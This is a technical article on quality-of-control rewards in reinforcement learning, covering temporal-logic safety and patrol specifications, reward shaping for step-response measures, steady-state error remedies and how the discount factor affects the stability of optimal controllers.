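# Quality-of-control rewards in reinforcement learning and their conflict with safety and temporal-logic specifications

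## Control tasks, rewards and temporal-logic specifications

A quality-of-control (QoC) reward is a number that scores how well a controller is performing at one moment, based on how small the error is, how little energy the motors use and how smoothly the machine moves. In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to look for the behaviour that earns the largest total reward over time. Engineers usually have other requirements too, such as that a patrol robot must not hit the wall and must actually patrol. They can write these as exact specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. A controller can score very well on the reward and still violate the specification, or satisfy it and score badly.

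### A robot, two rooms and a wall

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and the device or program that steers it the controller. Suppose the plant is a small robot that has to keep visiting two rooms, which are joined by two halls. The narrow hall takes two time steps to cross, and the robot has a 1% chance of scraping the wall on each crossing. The wide hall takes four time steps, and the robot never scrapes the wall there. Driving uses energy and standing still uses none.

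In their reinforcement learning textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) use the terms agent, environment and action where an engineer would use controller, plant and control signal. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and wheels and the calculation of the reward.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward R(s). For the robot, a state records its location, whether it is touching the wall and whether its motors are running. The actions are to rest or to drive towards a neighbouring location. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto point out that this is best seen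 as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a low battery slowed the robot down, the designer would have to add the battery level to the state.

*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) also gives each state a label, which lists the simple facts, or atomic propositions, that hold there. The robot needs three propositions: *room1*, *room2* and *wall*. Logical formulas refer to states only through these labels.

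A policy is the rule by which the controller picks actions, possibly at random and possibly with memory. The patrol robot does need memory. Halfway along the wide hall it should drive on towards the room it did not come from, and its state does not record which room that is. Bozkurt and colleagues handle this with a finite set of modes: the policy chooses its action from the state and the current mode together, and it may switch mode after each state it visits. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the robot produces a run, an infinite sequence of states ρ = s₀ s₁ s₂ …

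The QoC return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G(ρ) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … = Σ γᵗR(sₜ)

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35 and one forty steps ahead by about 0.015. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. Suppose the robot starts at rest in room 1 and receives a reward of 1 in every state with its motors off and 0 in every state with its motors on. If it never moves, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the highest possible.

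Energy use depends on the action, while R here depends on the state. Bozkurt (2024), in the thesis *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a designer can always solve this by including the action in the state, as the motor flag does for the robot. The learner must then find a policy with the highest expected return without knowing the transition probabilities in advance, and a model-free learner does this without estimating them.

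### Where "quality of control" comes from

The term "quality of control" (QoC) was used before reinforcement learning adopted it, in work on real-time systems, computers that must finish each calculation by a deadline. Controllers in these systems often share a processor, and a controller that runs less often tends to control less well. Martí, Fuertes and Fohler (2002), in *A Control Performance Metric for Real-Time Timing Constraints*, proposed a QoC metric that assigns a performance value to each choice of timing. The metric is based on the closed-loop error, the gap between the plant's actual and intended behaviour while the controller is correcting it. Later that year, the same three researchers and Krithi Ramamritham, in *Improving Quality-of-Control using Flexible Timing Constraints*, had the scheduler maximise the metric, so that a controller would run fast just after a disturbance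 and slowly once the plant had settled.

Årzén, Cervin and Henriksson (2003), in *Resource-Constrained Embedded Control Systems*, compared QoC with quality of service in multimedia and communication networks, and wanted designers to state acceptable ranges instead of single values for measures such as overshoot. In a technical report, *Optimization of Control Systems Performance via Soft Real-Time Quality-of-Service Management Techniques*, Martí, Lin and colleagues then tested the idea on simulated inverted pendulums, measuring performance by accumulated absolute angle. Allocating processor time to the pendulum with the largest error reduced error by more than 20% compared with a fixed allocation.

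Miroslav Pajic's group at Duke University applied the term quality of control (QoC) to security. In *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lesi, Jovanov and Pajic (2018) studied attackers who falsify sensor readings on their way to the controller. On the chip they tested, signing one measurement took about 100 microseconds, while the controller's own update took about 5. They therefore authenticated only some messages and calculated how much an attacker could then reduce QoC.

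In 2021, Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic defined QoC as the discounted return G(ρ) and ranked it third, below safety and a temporal-logic specification. Their definition is broader than that of the real-time researchers, who measured error, a physical quantity that should be small. The return can use any reward, and in the test problem of Bozkurt and colleagues the reward is 1 in one cell of a grid and 0 in every other, regardless of tracking error. Årzén and colleagues had considered a running total of error with a "forgetting factor", which gives less weight to past errors. The discount factor instead gives less weight to future rewards, which matters a great deal when the robot's task has no end.

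### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about a whole infinite run. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→), and with four temporal operators:

- Next: ○φ means that φ holds one step later. The formula □(*wall* → ○¬*wall*) requires the robot to be clear of the wall one step after any contact.
- Until: φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₂ holds at some point and φ₁ holds at every step before it. The formula ¬*wall* U *room2* requires the robot to reach room 2 and to stay off the wall on the way.
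- Eventually: ◇φ means that φ holds now or at some later step. The formula ◇*room2* requires at least one visit to room 2.
- Always: □φ means that φ holds now and at every later step. The formula □¬*wall* forbids any contact with the wall.

The only basic temporal operators are "next" (○) and "until" (U). "Eventually φ" (◇φ) is short for true U φ, and "always φ" (□φ) is short for ¬◇¬φ. Many authors write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □.

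Nesting the operators lets us express distinctions that are often unclear in English. □◇*room2* means that at every step the robot is in room 2 or will be there later, so it visits the room infinitely often. ◇□*room2* means that from some step onwards the robot stays in room 2. Manna and Pnueli (1990) sorted temporal properties into classes in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, and the four simplest classes cover most of what a controller designer needs.

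| Type | Example | In words | What a finite stretch of the run can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | □¬*wall* | never touch the wall | that the robot has failed |
| Reaching a goal | ◇*room2* | get to room 2 at least once | that the robot has succeeded |
| Recurrence | □◇*room1* ∧ □◇*room2* | keep visiting both rooms | nothing |
| Persistence ("eventually always") | ◇□*room1* | settle in room 1 for good | nothing |

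A single scrape proves that the robot broke its safety specification. *Verification of temporal properties of asynchronous systems*, part of the manual for the circuit-design tool Workcraft, describes safety properties as those whose violations have a finite witness. For a recurrence specification, no finite run can prove either violation or satisfaction. Even after ignoring room 2 for a million steps, a robot can still satisfy the patrol formula by patrolling from then on, and it can still violate the formula after a million faultless steps if it stops for good.

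Persistence specifications can make odd-looking behaviour optimal. In an example from Bozkurt's thesis, a robot has the specification ◇□*charging*, and an adversary can push it off its charger. If the robot takes the reliable route to the charger, the adversary can reduce its chance of success to zero. The robot does better on a route where it gets stuck at the charger with probability 0.1, because a stuck robot charges for ever.

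Safety and recurrence formulas are the most common in practice. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, lists 55 widely used LTL patterns by the most precise class that fits each one. Of these, 37 are safety, 12 are recurrence, one is pure goal-reaching and one is persistence. For robots, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and distilled them into 22 patterns. Their "patrolling" pattern is the recurrence formula in the table, and their "global avoidance" pattern is the safety formula. The patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications, which is decent evidence that a short list of formula shapes can cover most specifications.

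It is easy to write a temporal-logic formula that allows unintended behaviour. For the instruction to visit the kitchen and then the office, an expert might write ◇(*kitchen* ∧ ◇*office*), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then back to the office also satisfies this formula. To rule that out, the designer has to add ¬*office* U *kitchen*. Without this addition, a learner that maximises the chance of satisfying the formula is not penalised for visiting the office first.

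Patrol-and-avoid missions are common test cases. In *Hybrid Control from Scratch* (2020), a robot on a floor of about two metres by three patrols two locations and always avoids a third. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still uses these templates, taking its formulas from the robotic patterns of Menghi and co-workers, with patrol written as □◇ and avoidance as □¬. In reinforcement learning, *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses LTL to give robots both ordered goals and safety constraints that change during the task.

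### A graded total and a yes or no

The return adds up rewards of varying size and gives early steps the most weight, while a specification is either satisfied or violated by the run as a whole. Four runs of the patrol robot illustrate the difference. All four go through the wide hall, and their returns are computed with γ = 0.9.

| Run | QoC return | Keeps visiting both rooms? |
|---|---|---|
| Rests in room 1 for ever | 10 | no |
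| Rests for 40 steps, then patrols without pause | 9.85 | yes |
| Patrols for 40 steps, then rests for ever | 1.13 | no |
| Patrols without pause from the start | 1 | yes |

The return falls from each row of the table to the next, while the verdict alternates. Nothing that happens from step 40 onwards can change the return by more than 10 × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.15. But the patrol formula depends only on what happens after step 40, or after any later step, because every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies the formula or in a way that violates it. A larger γ delays the step after which the future has a negligible effect on the return, but such a step exists for any fixed γ below 1.

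The patrol formula, in turn, omits quantities that a reward can measure. It sets no limit on the time between visits, so a robot that crosses every four steps and a robot that crosses once a year both satisfy it, and it does not account for energy. Bozkurt and colleagues say they keep both kinds of objective because LTL usually cannot express the optimisation of a quantity, and a reward that captures a complicated task may be hard to write.

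Sutton and Barto are more optimistic about rewards. Their "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In their example, a can-collecting robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue after a flat battery, so the designer has declared one rescue to be as bad as three cans are good. That trade-off may be reasonable for cans and batteries, but many engineers would rather not specify one for a collision.

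### Three objectives

Chance affects the robot's movements, so a policy gives a probability distribution over runs and not one run. The yes or no of a specification then becomes a satisfaction probability. Write ψ for the safety specification □¬*wall*, φ for the patrol specification □◇*room1* ∧ □◇*room2*, and ρ ⊨ φ for "run ρ satisfies φ". A policy π has three scores:

Safety: Pr(ρ ⊨ ψ | π)

Specification: Pr(ρ ⊨ φ | π)

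Performance: E[G(ρ) | π]

Each of the three scores is a probability or an expected value over the runs that π produces, and is easy to calculate for simple policies. Suppose the robot either rests forever or crosses to the other room once every ten steps, always through the same hall, and a scrape does not slow it down.

| Policy | Safety | Specification | Expected QoC return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest for ever | 1 | 0 | 10 |
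| Cross by the wide hall | 1 | 1 | 7.19 |
| Cross by the narrow hall | 0 | 1 | 8.74 |

The narrow hall gives a higher reward because the robot drives for two steps in every ten instead of four. Its safety score is zero, even though 99 crossings in 100 are free of contact, because the robot keeps crossing forever. The chance of no contact in n crossings is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 after 100 crossings and goes to zero as n grows. Over an infinite run, any fixed risk per crossing makes failure certain, so the safety score is the same for a robot that scrapes the wall once in a thousand steps as for one that scrapes it constantly.

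A learner sees only finite stretches of single runs, so it cannot observe these probabilities directly. For the two logical scores, it needs a substitute reward. Designers build this reward with an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels and tracks progress on the formula. The QoC reward needs no such translation, but the designer still has to choose it.

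## Writing control performance as a reward

The patrol robot's reward so far has depended only on whether its motors are running. Suppose the robot must also park on a mark in room 2, one metre ahead. Control engineers judge such a manoeuvre by its step response, the path the plant's output takes after a sudden change of target. In this example, the error eₜ at step t is the target minus the robot's position, and the input uₜ is the distance the controller tells the wheels to drive in that step. Engineers have several standard measures for a whole step response, but reinforcement learning requires a single reward at each step.

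### Sums over steps and measures of the whole response

Some measures are already sums. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare controllers by mean squared error, accumulated absolute error and the mean squared change of input between steps. A minus sign in front of one step's term turns each of these into a reward. Classical optimal control combines two such terms in its quadratic cost, which as a reward reads

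rₜ = −(xₜ − x*)ᵀQ(xₜ − x*) − uₜᵀMuₜ

Here x* is the desired state, and the matrices Q and M set the price of each deviation and each input.

Other measures describe the response as a whole. *Reward system design for incorporating control performance* (Nagaki, 2015) lists four that engineers use for ordinary industrial controllers. Rise time is how long the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of the target value, and overshoot is how far it goes past the target. Settling time is how long the output takes to reach and stay within a chosen band, and steady-state error is the deviation that remains after the output settles.

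| Measure | Reward at step t | Do the rewards add up to the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −eₜ² | yes |
| Absolute error | −abs(eₜ) | yes |
| Time-weighted absolute error | −t × abs(eₜ) | yes, if the state includes the time |
| Input effort | −uₜ² | yes |
| Change of input | −(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)² | yes, if the state includes the last input |
| Rise time | −1 between 10% and 90% of the way | only if the output never turns back |
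| Settling time | −1 outside the band | only if the output never leaves the band again |
| Overshoot | a penalty for each step past the target | no, because overshoot is a maximum |
| Steady-state error | −abs(eₜ), or a bonus close to the target | no, because early errors count too |

Even the "yes" rows hold exactly only without discounting. Time weighting penalises late errors more heavily, but discounting counteracts this. With γ = 0.9, the combined weight t × 0.9ᵗ peaks around step 10 and then falls towards zero.

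Nagaki tested whether a reward based only on position and velocity could express a time requirement. An algorithm inferred one reward from 50 sample runs in which a sliding mass reached its target in one second, and another from 50 runs in which it took two seconds. The two rewards were almost the same, and controllers trained on either one took about a second. Nagaki therefore added the time, the starting position and the mode of a small automaton to the state, and gave each mode a simple reward.

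This worked, but with two flaws. The controller learned to avoid overshoot except when it started within 0.1 of the target, where the permitted band was too narrow for it to stay inside. In a second task, the rise time had to be between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, and the controller achieved 0.63 and 0.78 seconds from two starting points. But rise time was measured only after the mass had covered the first tenth of the distance, and the controller moved it slowly through that tenth, so the response was slow overall even though it met the requirement.

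### Two responses under three rewards

Here are two ways for the robot to reach its mark, with positions in metres.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fast response covers 90% of the distance in one step, but it overshoots by 30% and swings back and forth. The slow one needs three steps and never overshoots. Their totals without discounting depend on the reward:

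| Reward at step t | Fast | Slow | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −eₜ² | −1.28 | −1.46 | fast |
| −abs(eₜ) | −2.2 | −2.0 | slow |
| −eₜ² − 0.5(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)² | −2.01 | −1.56 | slow |

Squaring makes the penalty for small errors very small. All the swinging after step 1 loses the fast response only 0.27, while the slow response loses 0.36 at step 1 alone. Absolute error penalizes the swinging in proportion to its size. The last row also penalizes the fast response for its hard starts and stops, and it would stay ahead only if the weight on the change of input were below about 0.14.

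The discount factor matters as well. With γ = 0.9, the absolute-error scores become −1.82 for the fast response and −1.86 for the slow one, so the fast response wins again. (A low discount factor can even make an unstable controller optimal.)

The same two runs show that a per-step reward can fit a whole-response measure only loosely. With a 5% band, the fast response settles at step 9 but spends only seven steps outside the band, because it passes through the target twice on the way. It overshoots by 0.3 metres, but a penalty equal to the distance past the target adds up to 0.7, the same as for a robot that overshoots by 0.7 metres for one step. To penalise the peak instead, a designer can add the largest overshoot so far to the state and penalise only increases in it. Without discounting, those penalties add up to exactly the peak overshoot.

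### Why quadratic rewards leave an error

In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška (2014) observed that researchers had copied quadratic rewards from classical control, justifying them only by analogy. In their comparison, quadratic rewards could leave a notable steady-state error, which absolute-value rewards reduced.

The slope of the squared error e² is 2e, which falls to zero at the target. With distances in metres, reducing an error from 10 cm to 9 cm improves the squared-error reward by 0.0019, while removing the last centimetre improves it by only 0.0001. Under absolute error, removing any centimetre improves the reward by 0.01. A learned policy is never perfect, and one that falls short of the best reward by 0.0001 per step can rest 1 cm from the target under squared error but only 0.1 mm away under absolute error.

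A second cause arises when the plant needs a constant input to stay on target, as when a robot arm pushes against a spring. Suppose an input u holds the arm at position u and the target is 1, so the error e is 1 − u. With the reward −e² − λu², the best resting point has an error of λ/(1 + λ), or 9% of the target for λ = 0.1. The optimal policy has this error, so more training will not remove it. With −abs(e) − λu², the error at the best resting point is zero for any λ below 0.5. A designer can also keep the squares and penalise changes in the input instead of the input itself, because a constant input then incurs no penalty.

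Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, measured the leftover error on two simulated driving tasks. In cruise control, a car keeps its distance from a car ahead that drives at constant speed. In the other task, a car changes lane. The rewards for both tasks penalise the position error and the control input. The cruise-control reward also penalises the rate of change of the acceleration, and the lane-change reward penalises the rate of change of the wheel angle. They trained the controllers with DDPG, an algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate the return.

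| Reward in training | Final error, cruise control | Final error, lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 270 mm | 23 mm |
| Absolute value | 2.9 mm | 0.055 mm |
| Quadratic plus errors after a threshold step | 7.3 mm | 0.18 mm |
| Quadratic plus errors with rising weight | 9.2 mm | 0.49 mm |

A numerical optimiser with the same quadratic reward and a model of the car ended within 0.003 mm of the target in both tasks. The quadratic optimum was therefore on target here, and the learner failed to reach it. In cruise control, the learner's total reward was −9.24, only 1.3% worse than the optimiser's −9.12, but the car still ended 27 cm from the target.

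However, the absolute-value reward produced sharp spikes in the rates of change of acceleration and wheel angle in both driving tasks. One reason is that its slope does not shrink with the error, so the controller is rewarded for pushing hard until the error is gone. Another is that Wang and colleagues also used absolute values for the input and rate terms. This makes the total penalty for a change the same whether the controller makes it in one jump or in ten equal steps, whereas with squares the ten steps would incur a tenth of the jump's penalty.

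### Adding an integral term

The standard controller in industry removes steady-state error with an integral term, a running total of past errors. As long as an error remains, the total grows and the controller's correction gets stronger. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the square of such a total to the quadratic reward. Summing errors from the first step slowed training and sometimes prevented convergence, so they either started the sum after a threshold (step 125 of 600 in cruise control, step 30 of 150 in the lane change) or gave each error a weight that rises during the episode. This reduced the error by a factor of 29 to 128 without the large spikes, as the table above shows.

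The results deserve some caution because Wang and colleagues report one value per method, with no spread over repeated training runs. The state they list for cruise control also contains the distance error, the speed difference and the acceleration, but not the running total or the time. The reward therefore depends on history that is missing from the state, which violates the Markov assumption of an MDP. Adding both quantities to the state would fix this.

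Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, argue that reward design alone cannot remove steady-state error, because the error comes from approximate policies and finite training. They instead put the integral into the action by giving the neural network two outputs for each plant input. An integrator adds up one output over time, and the plant receives this total plus the other output. If the sum exceeds what the actuator can deliver, the integrator's total shrinks so it does not build up a useless surplus. A small extra penalty on both outputs, which fades to zero during training, helps the learner use them properly.

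Adding an integrator to the action reduced steady-state error by up to 52% compared with plain DDPG on an electric drive and a power-grid inverter. The reductions in the driving tasks were much larger, but Weber and colleagues' test was harder because it included disturbances and changing targets. Wang and colleagues kept the leading car's speed constant to exclude other sources of steady-state error. An integrator in the action also keeps working after training, when the reward is no longer used.

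The integral can also be an input to the controller. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They gave the controller the average error of the plasma current since the start of the run. In simulation, this considerably reduced the lasting bias in the current but slightly increased errors in the plasma's shape.

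### Steeper rewards near the target

Another remedy is to make the reward steeper near the target. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) adds a bonus of 0.1/(abs(e) + 0.05) whenever the error e is below 0.05. The bonus jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of this zone and rises to 2 at the target, where it is steepest.

Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, use a smoother shape to tune how fast a small drone settles and how accurately it hovers. Their baseline reward for horizontal distance d is proportional to

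0.6 exp(−0.5d²) + 0.4 exp(−20d²)

The wide first term guides the drone from far away. At 2 metres it is still 0.08, while the narrow second term is practically zero. At 5 cm, the drone loses less than 0.001 of the wide term and about 0.02 of the narrow one. Both terms are still flat at the exact target, like a quadratic reward, but the narrow one is far more sensitive to small errors.

They trained three controllers in simulation: a baseline, a faster "acrobatic" one and a slower "inspection" one. For the acrobatic controller they made the wide term steeper, and for the inspection controller they also raised the 20 in the narrow term to 150. In 100 trials per controller from random starting points, the steady-state errors stayed within the 2% band, and at least three quarters of the trials had no overshoot in position. The acrobatic controller settled fastest and the inspection controller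 slowest.

The method is a set of tuning rules and, unlike some other reward designs, does not guarantee a settling time. It is also unclear from the experiment how much of the difference came from the reward, because Lagos Suarez and colleagues also changed the conditions for ending an episode. These included the speed limit, which was 1.0 for the acrobatic controller and 0.2 for the inspection controller.

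One of their rules concerns a conflict between smoothness and accuracy. All three rewards penalize the squared change in action. If this penalty is too strong and the limit on rotation speed is also tight, the drone keeps a large steady-state error. The controller has to change its action to remove a small error, and the penalty for that change can exceed the reward gained from the improvement. They therefore cut the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.02 for the inspection controller. They report no separate measurements of this effect.

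The tokamak experiments show that a reward can be too steep. Tracey and colleagues set a "bad" error that earns a reward of 0.1 and a "good" error that earns 1. In a task where the plasma starts close to its target shape, they narrowed the range between them from 0.005–0.05 to 0–0.025, and the average shape error in simulation fell from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

In a harder task, the controller had to bring together two X-points, places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma vanishes. Training with the narrow reward from the start gave an average X-point error of 1.20 cm, worse than the 0.67 cm from the original reward. Early attempts received almost no reward, so the controller had nothing to show it how to improve. Training first with the wide reward and then with the narrow one reduced the error to 0.29 cm. Extra training with the wide reward reduced it only to 0.54 cm, so the narrower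 reward accounted for most of the improvement.

These gains carried over only partly to the real machine. In the simple task, the controller with the narrow reward was about twice as accurate in simulation as an otherwise up-to-date controller with the original reward, but on the real machine its shape error was larger, at 0.86 cm compared with 0.70 cm. In the X-point task, tracking error fell from 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment to 1.74 cm, but the controller lost the plasma after 0.58 seconds. Further tuning in simulation may achieve little once the reward requires more precision than the simulator has.

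### Velocity penalties

Designers often penalise velocity so that a robot will brake before it reaches the target. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (Zhang, Wang and Gao, 2026) shows that a reinforcement learner usually doesn't need this penalty. In a given state, a reward based on position alone is the same for every action, but the actions lead to different future positions. A robot that fails to brake will overshoot the target and earn less, so the estimated return already favours braking.

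They tested this on seven simulated tasks, including pendulums, a drone, a robot arm and a humanoid. Success required both a small position error and a low speed. With no velocity penalty, success rates ranged from 87% to 100%. Large penalties worsened performance. With the largest weight, the time the arm stayed within the success limits fell from 14.9 to 1.5 seconds, and the humanoid's time fell from 6.7 to 0.09 seconds.

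Part of the problem comes from rare moments of very high speed, whose squares are so large that they dominate the training of the network that estimates the return. In a run with a velocity penalty of weight 1, capping the squared speed in the penalty at 4 raised the holding time of a two-link pendulum from 0.02 to 5.7 seconds. This helps explain why clipping rewards often works in practice.

The controller still has to observe velocity. When Zhang and colleagues hid it, a double pendulum on a cart still reached the upright position in 99.5% of trials, but it stayed there for only 0.02 seconds instead of 8.9. They also proved that without friction or some other source of damping, no smooth, memoryless policy based on position alone can make the system settle at its target. Performance fell much less for the arm and the humanoid, because the arm's built-in joint controllers and the humanoid's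 contact with the ground provide damping.

One important exception was the seven-joint arm when its reward specified only the position and orientation of its hand. The arm could hold its hand in place while still moving its joints, and it met the joint speed limit only 9% of the time because it did so. Adding a velocity penalty with a weight of just 0.001 fixed this, as did setting a target for every joint. The result also doesn't cover comfort or wear. If passengers dislike sudden acceleration, smoothness is one of the designer's objectives and belongs in the reward, even though the car would stop without a smoothness term.

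### Units and trade-offs

When reward terms have different units, their raw sizes set an unintended trade-off. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes for testing controllers, includes a reactor with a concentration between 0.7 and 1 and a temperature between 300 and 350 kelvin. Squaring a concentration error of 0.05 and a temperature error of 5 kelvin gives 0.0025 and 25, so the concentration would barely affect a plain sum. *PC-Gym* divides each variable by its range before squaring. The two squared errors then become 0.028 and 0.01, and the designer can use weights to set the intended trade-off.

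The toolbox in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) also makes the weights add up to 1, which keeps the total reward between −1 and 0. Wang and colleagues divided each term by its largest expected value and gave each a weight of one third. Equal weights still set a trade-off between the terms, because changing an assumed maximum has the same effect as changing a weight.

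The form of a term can change its weight too. One of the rewards that Garcés and colleagues tested pays for progress, κ(eₜ₋₁² − eₜ²), where κ is a constant. Without discounting, these payments cancel out except for the first and last errors, so the fast and slow responses of the patrol robot would score the same. With discounting, the total is

κ[e₀² − (1 − γ)(e₁² + γe₂² + γ²e₃² + …)]

Apart from a constant, this is the squared-error reward multiplied by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the error counts for a hundredth as much, and any penalty on the input weighs a hundred times more relative to it, unless the designer raises κ.

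In tests with falsified data and interrupted communication, Garcés and colleagues found that training with this reward was fast but gave less robustness to attacks. A variant of the reward that also includes accumulated error gave the most robustness.

A weighted sum lets a good score on one term make up for a bad score on another. Tracey and colleagues reduce this with SmoothMax, which averages the component rewards xᵢ with weights proportional to wᵢ exp(αxᵢ). With α = 0 this is an ordinary weighted average, so two equally weighted components of 1.0 and 0.2 give 0.6. With α = −5 they give 0.21, close to the lower score, so the controller gains most by improving its weakest term. However, progress on any other term raises the reward very little, and Tracey and colleagues think this contributed to the failure in the X-point task.

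### When an episode ends early

Training usually proceeds in episodes, and many simulators stop an episode when the plant fails. A policy can then get a higher total reward by failing than by controlling the plant. Suppose the patrol robot has the reward −abs(eₜ), and tipping over ends the episode. If it tips over right after the first step, its total is −1. The slow response gets −2.0 and the fast one −2.2, so tipping over gives the highest total reward.

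Adding 1 to every reward reverses this. Over ten steps, the slow response then earns 8.0 and the fast one 7.8, while a robot that tips over after the first step earns 0. The gap between the slow and fast responses stays the same. The electric-motor toolbox also offers rewards shifted this way, but it does so because some algorithms learn differently from positive and negative rewards. If an episode ends when the robot reaches its target, however, positive rewards can create the opposite problem, because a robot that waits just short of the target keeps earning rewards.

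In *System stabilization with policy optimization on unstable latent manifolds*, Werner and Peherstorfer (2024) use negative rewards and add a penalty for the missing steps when instability ends an episode early. The reward at each step is roughly the negative of the distance from the target. The added penalty is an estimate of the remaining penalties, in which the number of missing steps appears under a square root. At a distance of 1 with 100 steps to go, it is about 10, although staying at that distance would have added up to 100. This may be enough for the unstable systems they study, where the distance is already huge when an episode stops. A designer who stops episodes at a small deviation would have to apply the full penalty for the missing steps.

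Stopping rules also act as penalties that do not appear in the reward formula. In the baseline reward of Lagos Suarez and colleagues, a drone that hovers exactly on target earns 0.80 per step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted future rewards sum to 80, and it loses all of them if it exceeds the speed limit once. The velocity term in the same reward is at most 0.1 per step, so the stopping rule can influence the drone's speed more than the term meant to control it.

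## Choosing the discount factor so that the controller stays stable

If the discount factor γ is too small, the controller with the highest QoC return can let the error grow without bound, even when the reward penalises that error at every step. Raising γ usually prevents this but makes learning harder, so the designer needs to know how large γ has to be.

A target state is asymptotically stable if a plant that starts near it stays near it and approaches it over time. It is exponentially stable if the distance to the target also shrinks at least as fast as some fixed percentage per step. For a linear system xₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ with its target at zero, the two properties are equivalent, and they hold exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix F has an absolute value below 1.

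### An optimal controller that is unstable

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard problem for studying this, because its optimal controller has a formula. The plant is xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, and each step has the quadratic cost xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀMuₜ. Minimising the discounted cost maximises the QoC return.

Rudolf Kalman solved the problem without discounting. According to Granzotto (2019), in *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees*, Kalman warned that engineers often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that an optimal controller must be stable. Without discounting, an optimal controller is stable if the plant is stabilisable, meaning that some feedback makes it stable, and detectable, meaning that any unstable motion shows up in the cost. With discounting, an optimal controller can be unstable even when the plant meets both conditions.

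The lowest discounted cost from state x is xᵀPx, where P solves the discounted Riccati equation, given here as in Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*:

P = Q + γAᵀPA − γ²AᵀPB(M + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The optimal input is u = −γ(M + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPAx.

A one-dimensional example shows how this controller can fail. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, take it from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. The plant is xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ, so its state doubles at every step without control, and each step costs x² + u². The Riccati equation becomes

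γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

and P is its positive root. Under the optimal input, each step multiplies the state by 2/(1 + γP). This factor is below 1 only if γP is above 1. Putting P = 1/γ into the equation gives 2/γ = 6, so the controller is stable only for γ above 1/3.

| γ | Optimal input | Factor per step | State after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.62x | 1.38 | about 650 |
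| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72 | 0.0014 |
| 0.99 | −1.61x | 0.39 | 0.000000005 |

### Why the cost stays finite

With γ = 0.2, each step multiplies the squared state by 1.38² ≈ 1.91 and its weight by 0.2, so the discounted cost of each step is only 0.38 times that of the step before. By step 20 the state has reached 650, yet that step adds only about six billionths to a total cost of 2.24.

The cost stays finite as long as √γ times the factor by which the state is multiplied at each step is below 1. Here that product is 0.62. At γ = 0.2, even a controller that does nothing has a finite cost of 5, although the state doubles at every step.

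If we multiply the state and input at step t by γ to the power t/2, the discounted problem becomes an undiscounted one for a plant whose A and B are both multiplied by √γ. At γ = 0.2, the factor of 2 becomes 0.89, so the controller is optimal for a scaled plant that settles without control. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves the continuous-time version of this result.

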